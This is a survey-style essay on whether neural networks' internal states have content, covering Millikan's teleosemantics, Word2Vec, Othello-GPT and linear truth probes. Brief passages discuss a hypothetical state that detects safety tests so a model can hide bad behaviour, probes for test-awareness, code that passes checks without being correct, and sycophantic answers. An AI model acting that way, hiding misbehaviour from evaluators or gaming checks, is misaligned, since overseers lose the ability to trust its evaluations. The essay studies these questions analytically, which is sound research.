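### Word embeddings

The most detailed application of Millikan's theory to a network is Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), which analyses the vectors that an early, simple algorithm assigns to words. Umeå University's announcement of an earlier talk with the same title identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2Vec has no attention mechanism and no fine-tuning, so it is easier to say what produces the vectors and what consumes them.

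In one version of Word2Vec, the network receives a word and predicts which words appear near it. Each word w has an embedding, u, and each possible neighbor c has an output vector, v. In its basic form, the network calculates:

P(c | w) = exp(u_w · v_c) / Σ exp(u_w · v_c′)

The sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. The step that looks up u is the natural candidate for the producer, and the step that compares u with the output vectors is the one for the consumer. As in the two-weight network, training changes the embedding only through the consumer. The gradient on u_w is Σ P(c′ | w) v_c′ − v_c, a combination of output vectors. Each step moves the embedding toward the output vector of the neighbor that appeared and away from the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the network assigned to their words.

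Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's call. Their descriptive content is facts about the contexts in which words appear, and their directive content is presumably an instruction to the output step to make certain neighbors more probable. Mallory also distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so finding a direction in the embeddings that tracks gender, for example, does not show what any one embedding represents.

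Mallory argues that embeddings also meet Millikan's mapping requirement. The formula suggests how, since a definite change in the vector corresponds to a definite change in the claim about contexts. Adding a vector d to an embedding multiplies the odds of neighbor c relative to neighbor c′ by exp(d · (v_c − v_c′)). If the dot product is 2, for example, c becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to c′.

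Engineers often discard the output vectors after training and use the embeddings for other tasks, such as sorting product reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. The embeddings then have a new consumer that was not involved in training them. They still represent facts about contexts if functions come only from the original training, but they may now represent whether a word expresses approval if functions come from present use.

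### The accidental network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp assembling his exact double, Swampman. The equivalent for a network is a set of weights that arose by chance but matches a trained model's. Training takes the two-weight network to about w₁ = 1.31 and w₂ = 2.29, whose product is 3. A random number generator could produce the same two numbers, and the resulting network would give the same output for every input. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion, so it will never happen. The case is still useful for testing whether a network's content depends on what the network does or on how it came to do it.

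If function comes from history, the accidental network represents nothing. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), call the corresponding verdict about a creature with no selection history "an arguably bad result". Papineau has answered that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, just as chemistry tells us that water is H₂O. Being able to imagine a different liquid that behaves exactly like water is no evidence that water isn't H₂O.

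Shea's version makes the result less extreme. As Landau and Keren report, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that he can gain it once he starts learning from feedback. Most deployed models have fixed weights, so an accidental one would have no content until someone trained it. The two-weight case is stranger because the accidental network already has zero error, so training would not change it. A defender of Shea would have to say whether feedback can give weights a function without changing them.

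Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a version of teleosemantics that need not appeal to history. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he takes a thing to mean what it has been optimized to reflect. Mutual information between a map and a coastline is symmetrical, but optimization gives the relation a direction, because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the coastline, not the reverse. Lies are a difficulty for this view because someone who says that the sun is green has not chosen the words to fit the facts. Demski answers that words get their meaning from a wider process, in which a community keeps them reliable by correcting misuse and discouraging lying.

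He then distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if some process, such as evolution or gradient descent, made it what it is. It is structurally optimized if assuming that it is optimized lets one predict it well. Swampman's thoughts meet the structural standard, because someone who expects them to fit his surroundings will predict him successfully. The accidental network meets it for the same reason. Gas particles that briefly happen to form "1+1=2" also meet it, which is a drawback of the standard. Demski thinks the choice between the two senses depends largely on which of these results one prefers.

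One commenter on the post tried to exclude the gas without appealing to history, by proposing that a state has content if it stands between a working producer and a working consumer, whether or not any process optimized them. Swampman's states could then have content, but the gas's could not, because it has no such mechanisms. The commenter conceded that a system can have many consumers, and that without a history of selection it may be unclear which of them the state is for. This is a problem for the residual stream, where dozens of layers may use the same state in different ways.

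### Functions from deployment

A third approach derives functions from people's purposes. Iwan Williams defends it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 conference. In a 2025 paper, he used training history to decide what a model's tasks are. He now holds that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. A component's function is whatever it does to help the system perform its deployment function.

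One objection is that engineers don't know what most components of a network do, so they cannot have intended the components to do it. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so in his view forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

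Williams argues that deployment functions, like historical ones, allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, because a component that is supposed to carry information about something can fail to do so. He prefers deployment functions because interpretability researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use a model for, regardless of the role training gave it. But deployment functions make content depend on people's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a theory of how anything comes to represent in the first place cannot rely on such functions, since intentions are already about something. Williams's account could explain what a model's states represent for the people who use it, just as we can explain what a map represents, but it would not show that a model has representations independently of its makers and users.

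The three approaches give different verdicts on the same state:

| Case | Function from history | Structural optimization | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental weights that nobody uses | No content | Same content as in the trained model | No content |
| Accidental weights that people use to check facts | No content before further training | Same content as in the trained model | Content that depends on how the state helps to check facts |
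| A unit that training kept for tracking familiar wording, now used to check facts | Familiar wording | Whichever content best predicts its present behavior | Truth, if tracking truth is how it helps |
| A state that detects safety tests and helps the model hide bad behavior | Content, if training favoured it for this effect | Content, if it predictably tracks tests | No content from this effect, unless someone wants the model to hide bad behavior |

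The choice affects what counts as an error. If a familiar falsehood activates the unit that tracks familiar wording, the unit has done what training selected it to do, so on the historical approach this is not an error. But if people use the model to check facts, and the unit usually helps by tracking truth, the same activation is a misrepresentation. The unit's content could also change if people began using the model for something else, even if its weights stayed the same.

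The state that detects tests is a harder case for Williams. He notes that researchers look for representations partly to predict failures, and a model that behaves well only during tests would be an important failure. But this state helps the model do something its developers and users do not want, so it has no deployment function to track tests. A historical account can explain why the state represents tests if training rewarded the model for behaving differently during them. If the state arose as a by-product that training never favoured, it could still represent tests only on the structural approach.

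## Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

Even if training gives functions to a model's states, those functions might concern the world or only text. Suppose a language model has just processed "Paris is a city in", and one of its states makes "France" more probable as the next token. The state might represent that Paris is in France, or only that "France" is likely to come next. These readings differ on what would make the state mistaken. If everyone who wrote the training text had wrongly placed Paris in Belgium, a state that made "Belgium" more probable would be false on the first reading but correct on the second.

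### The fly, the speck and the retinal image

This question is an instance of the proximal-or-distal problem. A state usually comes at the end of a chain of causes, and a theory of content has to explain why the state is about a far (distal) link rather than a near (proximal) one. In the frog's case, a fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers the state that guides the tongue. The dispute over whether the state represents a fly or a small dark speck is about how to describe something in front of the frog. The retinal image is a third candidate, inside the eye, and the state correlates with it better than with the other two.

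Consumer semantics can rule out the retinal image as the content of a frog's visual state because it starts from the consumer's success. In the past, snapping fed frogs only when food was there, so the content is something outside the eye.

The same reasoning gives a different result for a pre-trained model. Paris is in France, people write that it is, and their text shapes the model's states. But training compares the model's prediction with the next token, so a consumer that predicts "France" succeeds if the next token is "France", wherever Paris is. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to predict what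 people write.

Pre-training can penalize a model for being accurate about the world. Suppose that in some body of text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these proportions has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39. Training the second model on this text by gradient descent would move its predictions toward the 70/30 split, making them less accurate about Australia.

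### Truth as a means to prediction

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a chef makes no mistake by not being one. A pre-trained model's states are there to help it match the probabilities in its training data, so they are defective if they lead to the wrong probabilities, but not merely because they are false. The argument also covers a model that contains a detailed picture of the world behind the text, because if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text best, that picture would not be defective.

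Hofweber and colleagues grant that such a picture represents the world, since otherwise it could not be false about the world. They conclude only that it isn't a belief. Whether a state represents the world and whether it is a belief are harder to separate in Millikan's theory, because a descriptive state's truth condition is whatever its consumer needs to succeed as designed. If inaccurate pictures were regularly as useful for prediction as accurate ones, the consumer would not need accuracy, and it would be doubtful that the pictures were about the world at all.

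One reply is that a model may predict well by tracking the truth. Natural selection favored true beliefs in animals only because they helped the animals survive and reproduce, so if serving a further purpose prevented a state from having truth as its standard, animals would have no beliefs. Papineau's distinction between a component's own function and the functions it shares with others also applies here. An early layer could have the function of tracking a fact even though later layers use the fact only to predict a word.

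Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect states about the world. People can describe one situation in a vast number of ways. A model could memorize what follows each description, or it could work out the situation and use that to predict what follows any of them. The second method needs far fewer weights, so training should favour states that track the situation. In their terms, predicting the next token is a model's "proximate" function, but its states can also acquire "ultimate" functions that involve the world. They make this claim about pre-training tentatively and only for some domains, particularly those with strict rules. Their main evidence is a network that learned a board game.

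### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start filled. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on which player owns each disc on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as A4 or H6, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The model started with random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board, which squares were neighbours or that discs changed colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of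 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This model had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, while the same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% on an untrained network.

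Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they classify discs by whether they belong to the current player. These probes were right about up to 99.6% of the squares, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white. Because the players alternate, a disc that keeps its colour switches between "mine" and "yours" at each move. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum.

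To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, repeating the adjustment at each later layer. If the altered position allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Nanda and colleagues made the change by simple addition:

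x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream, p is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. In both experiments, the predictions shifted to fit the altered board:

| Experiment | Change | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One square, in positions that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
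| Li and colleagues | One square, in positions that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended these results by training seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovering the board from them with up to 99% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows why the interventions matter. It reports that a single-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time and that a probe could read the board from it, but changing the encoded board did not change the network's moves in the expected way. Consumer semantics would treat this as information without a consumer. In a four-layer network, changing the encoded board did change the moves as expected.

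### Board state or legal moves?

Training only rewarded predicting the next move, so the states might represent which moves are legal rather than the board. The interventions are evidence against this, at least for the directions that encode single squares. Changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" can make a move legal in one position, make it illegal in another and have no effect in a third, depending on the other discs. The direction has a constant relation to the disc but not to any set of moves, so Millikan's mapping rule is much simpler if the content is "this disc is mine". The unreachable positions also support this reading, because the network cannot have memorized legal moves for positions that never occurred in training.

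Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a different result with another method. They repeatedly trained Othello models further on small sets of examples in which the correct output, 0 or 1, depended only on the board. A model that generalized from the board would give the same output for two lists of moves that led to the same position, and often different outputs for different positions. The models tended instead to generalize according to which moves were legal next. In a parallel experiment, the researchers took a transformer that predicted planets' orbits accurately and trained it to predict the forces on the planets. Its predictions followed a nonsensical law of gravity.

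Both Othello results could be correct if earlier states encode the discs and later states encode the legal moves. Further training doesn't reveal which states the original consumers used, because it creates a new consumer, which may rely on whatever is easiest to read near the output. But the network doesn't always work out the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move, it often reached the correct legal moves before the layer where a probe could read every square correctly. They suggest that simpler methods work when the board is nearly full. Even late in the game, however, changing the encoded board changed the predictions. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, they averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the change.

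A cleaner test would keep the board the same and change which moves are legal. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a family of games suited to this, because each game has separate rules for updating the board and for determining which moves are legal.

Studying Othello-GPT provides good evidence that its states represent the board and not just legal moves, but it can't show that they represent anything beyond text. A program generated the 20 million games, and nobody played them on a physical board. The list of moves also determines the position exactly, so "this disc is mine" is equivalent to a complicated claim about the list. By contrast, the order of words in a text doesn't guarantee that Paris is in France.

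Suppose people played the games and a scribe recorded them, sometimes writing down the wrong square. The players' later moves would still depend on the real board, so a state that tracked the real board would predict the rest of the record better than one that tracked the board as recorded. Training would then favour tracking the world as a means to predicting text. It would not do so where every writer makes the same mistake and the mistake leaves no trace elsewhere in the text, because tracking the truth would not improve any prediction.

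### Two structures that both fit

For ordinary language models, much of the evidence comes from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside the model, as distances on a map match distances between towns. For example, the arrangement of a model's activations for colour words partly matches the similarities between the colours, and probes can recover the locations of places from a model's activations.

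*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* draws on evidence of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of representation, including some that require a state to carry information about the world and some that require its structure to match the world's. They conclude that there is strong evidence on these theories that language models represent the world. Agreement between the theories is a good reply to the view that models represent nothing, but a weaker reply to the view that they represent text, because the same activations also carry information about text and match its patterns. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations partly drive the models' behavior but remains neutral on whether they are about text or the world.

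Williams explains that a correspondence supports representation only if later processing responds to the internal relations and the match helps to explain the system's success. Distances between points in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. For a language model, patterns in text are always a rival explanation for a correspondence. An internal structure might match geography only because it matches how people write about geography.

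He proposes altering the internal structure to fit either the world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test requires cases where the two differ, as they would if "Australia" appeared more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Improvement means predicting more probable tokens for a model that has only been pre-trained, and giving more accurate answers for one fine-tuned for accuracy.

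Williams discusses an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) that comes close to testing this. When they moved a model's activations for a city away from those that matched its real coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. Moving them closer helped only slightly. But they measured whether the answers were true, although the models had only been pre-trained to predict text, and they did not vary how well the activations matched word statistics. The experiment shows that the structure affects the models' answers, but not whether they succeed because it corresponds to the cities' real locations or to word statistics.

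### The facts or what raters believe

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that when people fine-tune a model by rewarding accurate answers, some of its internal states persist because they carry information about the world, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning could determine whether a model has content, since it is a small part of training and pre-training already accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate, since simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but it has an odd consequence, which they accept. If pre-training alone happened to produce the same weights as pre-training and fine-tuning together, the first model would lack the contents that the second owed to fine-tuning, even though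 the two would behave identically.

A more serious objection is that people can reward only what they believe is accurate. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues on teleosemantic grounds that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these states toward human beliefs as expressed in text and ratings. The paper adds that a system can understand things without having states about the world, so its conclusion doesn't settle what models can do.

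Comparing the raters with the frog's retina makes the objection stronger. A frog gets no food from snapping at an image with no food behind it, but a model earns the same reward for a false answer as for a true one if the raters believe it. If raters approve 1,000 answers and are wrong about 50 of them, their beliefs explain all 1,000 rewards, while the truth of the answers can explain at most 950, and only because the raters recognized it. The reasoning that the frog's state represents food rather than an image on its retina therefore seems to imply that the model's states represent the raters' beliefs. Cojocariu similarly argues that language models get their connection to the world from the people who rate them.

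Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on others for much of what they represent. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it concern uranium itself, not what experts believe. The comparison shows that a state can have content even if its connection to the world is indirect. However, people can also use what they have learned in ways that succeed only if it is true, regardless of who approves of it. Fine-tuning on ratings alone does not give a model's states this kind of success.

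Hofweber and colleagues allow that truth can become the standard for a model's states through fine-tuning for truthfulness, through perception, or through training on text that developers selected because it was true. Training on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe, and a camera only to how things appear.

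### Tools, robots and checked answers

Developers now also train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as running the code a model writes. If training keeps a state because it tracks whether a program will halt, and programs that halt pass the check, the state's success depends on a fact about the program, not on anyone's opinion. This makes a stronger case for content beyond text than ratings do, but only for the facts the check depends on, so it would not affect a state about Paris. The check can also become a new proximal link, since incorrect code that passes the tests earns the same reward as correct code. If the check only compares answers with a stored key, the standard is again what the key's writer believed.

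Tool use has a similar effect only if its results feed into training. A search engine gives a model more text, and being able to search doesn't by itself change what the model's states are for. If training rewards a model when a file it was asked to create actually exists, the reward depends on the state of a computer.

Adding a camera or a body isn't enough either, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides a request into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found, in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, that training on pictures of the board as well as lists of moves improved performance and made the internal representations more robust. But a picture, like text, is a proximal link, and a model could become better at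 using pictures without representing anything beyond them.

Newer robot models are more like the frog. In a reflection on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. They argue that some states persist in these systems because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. Suppose a state tracks where a cup is, and training kept it because grasps succeeded when the cup was there. Consumer semantics then gives as good a reason to think that this state represents the cup's location as to think that the frog's state represents food. The reason is weaker if training rewards the robot only for copying recorded movements, because matching the record would then count as success whether or not the robot picked up the cup.

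Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts, because very different pressures shaped the two. A state might then represent neither "Paris is in France" nor "'France' is likely here" exactly. Othello-GPT is a mild example, since researchers first looked for black and white discs, but the network's states encoded "mine" and "yours".

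## Does a linear direction for truth show that a model represents truth?

To detect lies from a model's internals, researchers need a state that differs between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false. Many have looked for a direction in activation space that separates the two. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, v a fixed vector of the same length and b a constant, a property is linearly represented when

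score = v · h + b

is high for inputs that have the property and low for inputs that lack it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode many properties in this way. The word "representation" has its loose sense here, since the score can be accurate even if nothing in the network uses it.

People who say that a model linearly represents truth may mean that a researcher can compute a truth score as a linear function of the model's activations, that the model's later layers compute such a score, or that moving the activations along a direction changes the model's output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) formalized the linear representation hypothesis and connected separate definitions of it to probing and steering.

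Even the best direction for reading truth from activations can differ from the best direction for altering it. Suppose that truth shifts a pair of activations by (1, 0) and familiar wording shifts them by (1, 1). A probe that responds to truth but not to wording must point along (1, −1), because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0 while (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1. But adding (1, −1) to the activations would move them two steps toward truth and one step away from familiar wording, whereas adding (1, 0) would change only truth.

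### What a probe may be reading

To train a truth probe, researchers run labelled sentences through a model and record the activations, usually at the last token, where attention has brought in information from the whole sentence. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjust v until the probe's scores match the labels. Then they test the probe on new sentences.

Testing the probe on new sentences is essential because a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, and with that many numbers a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 sentences, including one decided by coin tosses. Even new sentences don't fully rule out memorization if they contain the same words, because the probe may have memorized a label for each word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. As the research notes *Probes and Validity* explain, a control task can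 give each distinct word a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorizing. If a probe for parts of speech scores 95% on the real task and 80% on the control, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 15 points.

A selective probe can still find information that the network doesn't need. Baker and colleagues describe an image network trained only to name an object's category, which doesn't depend on the object's orientation. A linear probe could read the orientation from the network's middle layers, though not from its input or output layers. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues found that language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

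Yetman distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the network can exploit. A probe more powerful than the network might extract something that no later layer could. Yetman therefore recommends small probes, reasoning that the network can extract what a weaker probe can, just as an adult can follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can follow. A small probe's success is evidence that the network could use the information, but the orientation example shows that the network may not use it.

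### Negation

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained non-linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen, such as animals after training on cities and companies, and it usually did well. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. It remained poor even after they added the original statements and some other negated ones to the training data. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth only in simple sentences.

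A small example shows how a probe can get negations backwards. Let a be 1 if a city and a country are closely associated and −1 if they aren't, and let n be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't:

| Sentence | a | n | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | −1 | True |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | False |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | False |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | 1 | True |

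A probe trained on the first two sentences can classify both correctly using a alone, but it will then misclassify the other two. More training won't help a linear probe that has only a and n to work with, because no direction separates the true sentences from the false ones, even though a and n together determine which are true. A score v₁a + v₂n + b would have to be positive for both true sentences and negative for both false ones. The scores of the true sentences add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores of the false sentences also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative as well.

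Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on sentences of that kind. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well. The network therefore does further computation between these layers that makes truth linearly readable, whether or not any later computation depends on it.

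Yetman replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe tracking a correlate of truth still shows that the activations carry information about truth. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects. The comparison is fair, but it depends on what the rest of the brain does with the cells' activity, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the activations.

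### The geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to meet these objections with simpler data and with interventions. They wrote sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with opposites such as negated sentences. They also included nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, to check whether probes were detecting truth or just probable text. The correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text was 0.95 for the sentences about Spanish words and −0.89 for their negated versions. It was negative for the negated versions because the most probable word can make a negated sentence false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in".

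Their preferred probe used the difference between two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. In the earlier example, if wording varied independently of truth, μ⁺ − μ⁻ would be (1, 0), the direction along which truth moves the activations. They compared this method with logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, which tends to find a direction tilted away from other features.

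In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish sentences as true or false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverged. These results are hard to explain if the truth probes only detected probable text.

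To find out whether the models used the direction, Marks and Tegmark gave them a prompt with two Spanish sentences labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third to label. They added θ to the activations near the end of a false sentence, or subtracted it for a true one, with θ scaled to the gap between the average false statement and the average true one. They measured the effect as a share of the normal difference between true and false sentences. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally −0.8 for false sentences and 0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raises it from −0.8 to 0.56 has an effect of 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. The averages were:

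| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City sentences and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
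| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These experiments went further than much earlier work. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reported that the models it evaluated met several criteria for having concepts but failed the causal ones. Marks and Tegmark showed that a direction found using sentences about cities affects how a model labels sentences about Spanish.

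In the last row of the table, a direction that was a poor guide to truth still changed the labels substantially. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish sentences. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish sentences, where the true ones tend to be improbable, would help show whether truth or probability explains the effect. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that, because they used uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from being commonly believed or being verifiable.

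### One direction or many?

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that a model has a single truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned whether every model has a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer for reading truth depends on the task. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements that require counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction.

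In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user. The label in these cases depends on whether the model changed its answer, and its original answer could have been wrong, so the low score doesn't quite show a failure to detect truth.

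The direction also succeeded on fiction, where the data counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Because it groups this sentence with facts about boiling water, it may track agreement with the relevant body of text rather than truth about the actual world.

When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their data, it worked on every kind of data, including sycophantic answers, which are changed to please a user. They conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones. But a probe could do this even if the network had no general code for truth. If facts differ from falsehoods only along v₁, and honest answers differ from sycophantic ones only along v₂, then the direction v₁ + v₂ can separate both pairs, provided that the two directions don't interfere. The researcher would then have created the general direction by adding two codes that are separate in the network.

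Their steering experiments give this possibility some support. Moving the activations along specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas moving them along the general direction slightly reduced performance. A direction that is excellent for distinguishing true statements from false ones can therefore be poor for changing what the model does. Marks and Tegmark found the reverse with likely text.

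### The researcher's choice of prompt

Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) raises a more basic doubt about how researchers find directions. Noël studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another. One set announces a test and the other reads like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each, paired them in all 36 ways and kept the rest of the text identical.

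Two directions built from the same wording but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means parallel. Directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher could have concluded either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware. Word counts alone also separated the two classes in the evaluation data, with an AUROC of 0.993.

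Noël did not test truth probes, but points out that researchers build truth directions by the same method. The problem with word counts should be much smaller for Marks and Tegmark's city sentences, because the same cities and countries can appear in true and false sentences. It is also hard to explain by wording why their directions transfer between subjects. Sensitivity to prompts is more worrying, especially since Poulis and colleagues found that instructions affect truth directions too. If later layers use one fixed direction, good estimates of it should agree whichever prompt the researcher chose. When the estimates disagree, at least some of them include something that those layers don't use in that way.

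### Harding's tests

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding then gives an experimental test for each criterion.

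A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a property. The mutual information between the property and the activations is at least the property's entropy minus the probe's average loss on new data.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher makes that information harder to read from the activations, leaves information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has disturbed something else. Because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activations, Harding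 requires the information to become less available to every successful probe that plausibly reads them as those layers do. In practice, a researcher would train several such probes.

The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations toward "noun" without changing other properties. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

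Marks and Tegmark did something like the reverse of this last test. They moved the activations toward the wrong label, and the model's answers became wrong. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction when labelling sentences. Harding's test for misrepresentation would take falsehoods that a model labels "TRUE" and check whether moving the activations toward "false" corrects the labels. The intervention would also have to leave other features unchanged, including how familiar and how probable the sentence is. There is weaker evidence that models use the general direction Ying and colleagues found, but the poor results of steering don't rule it out. Steering adds a vector that may push the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, whereas Harding's test removes information.

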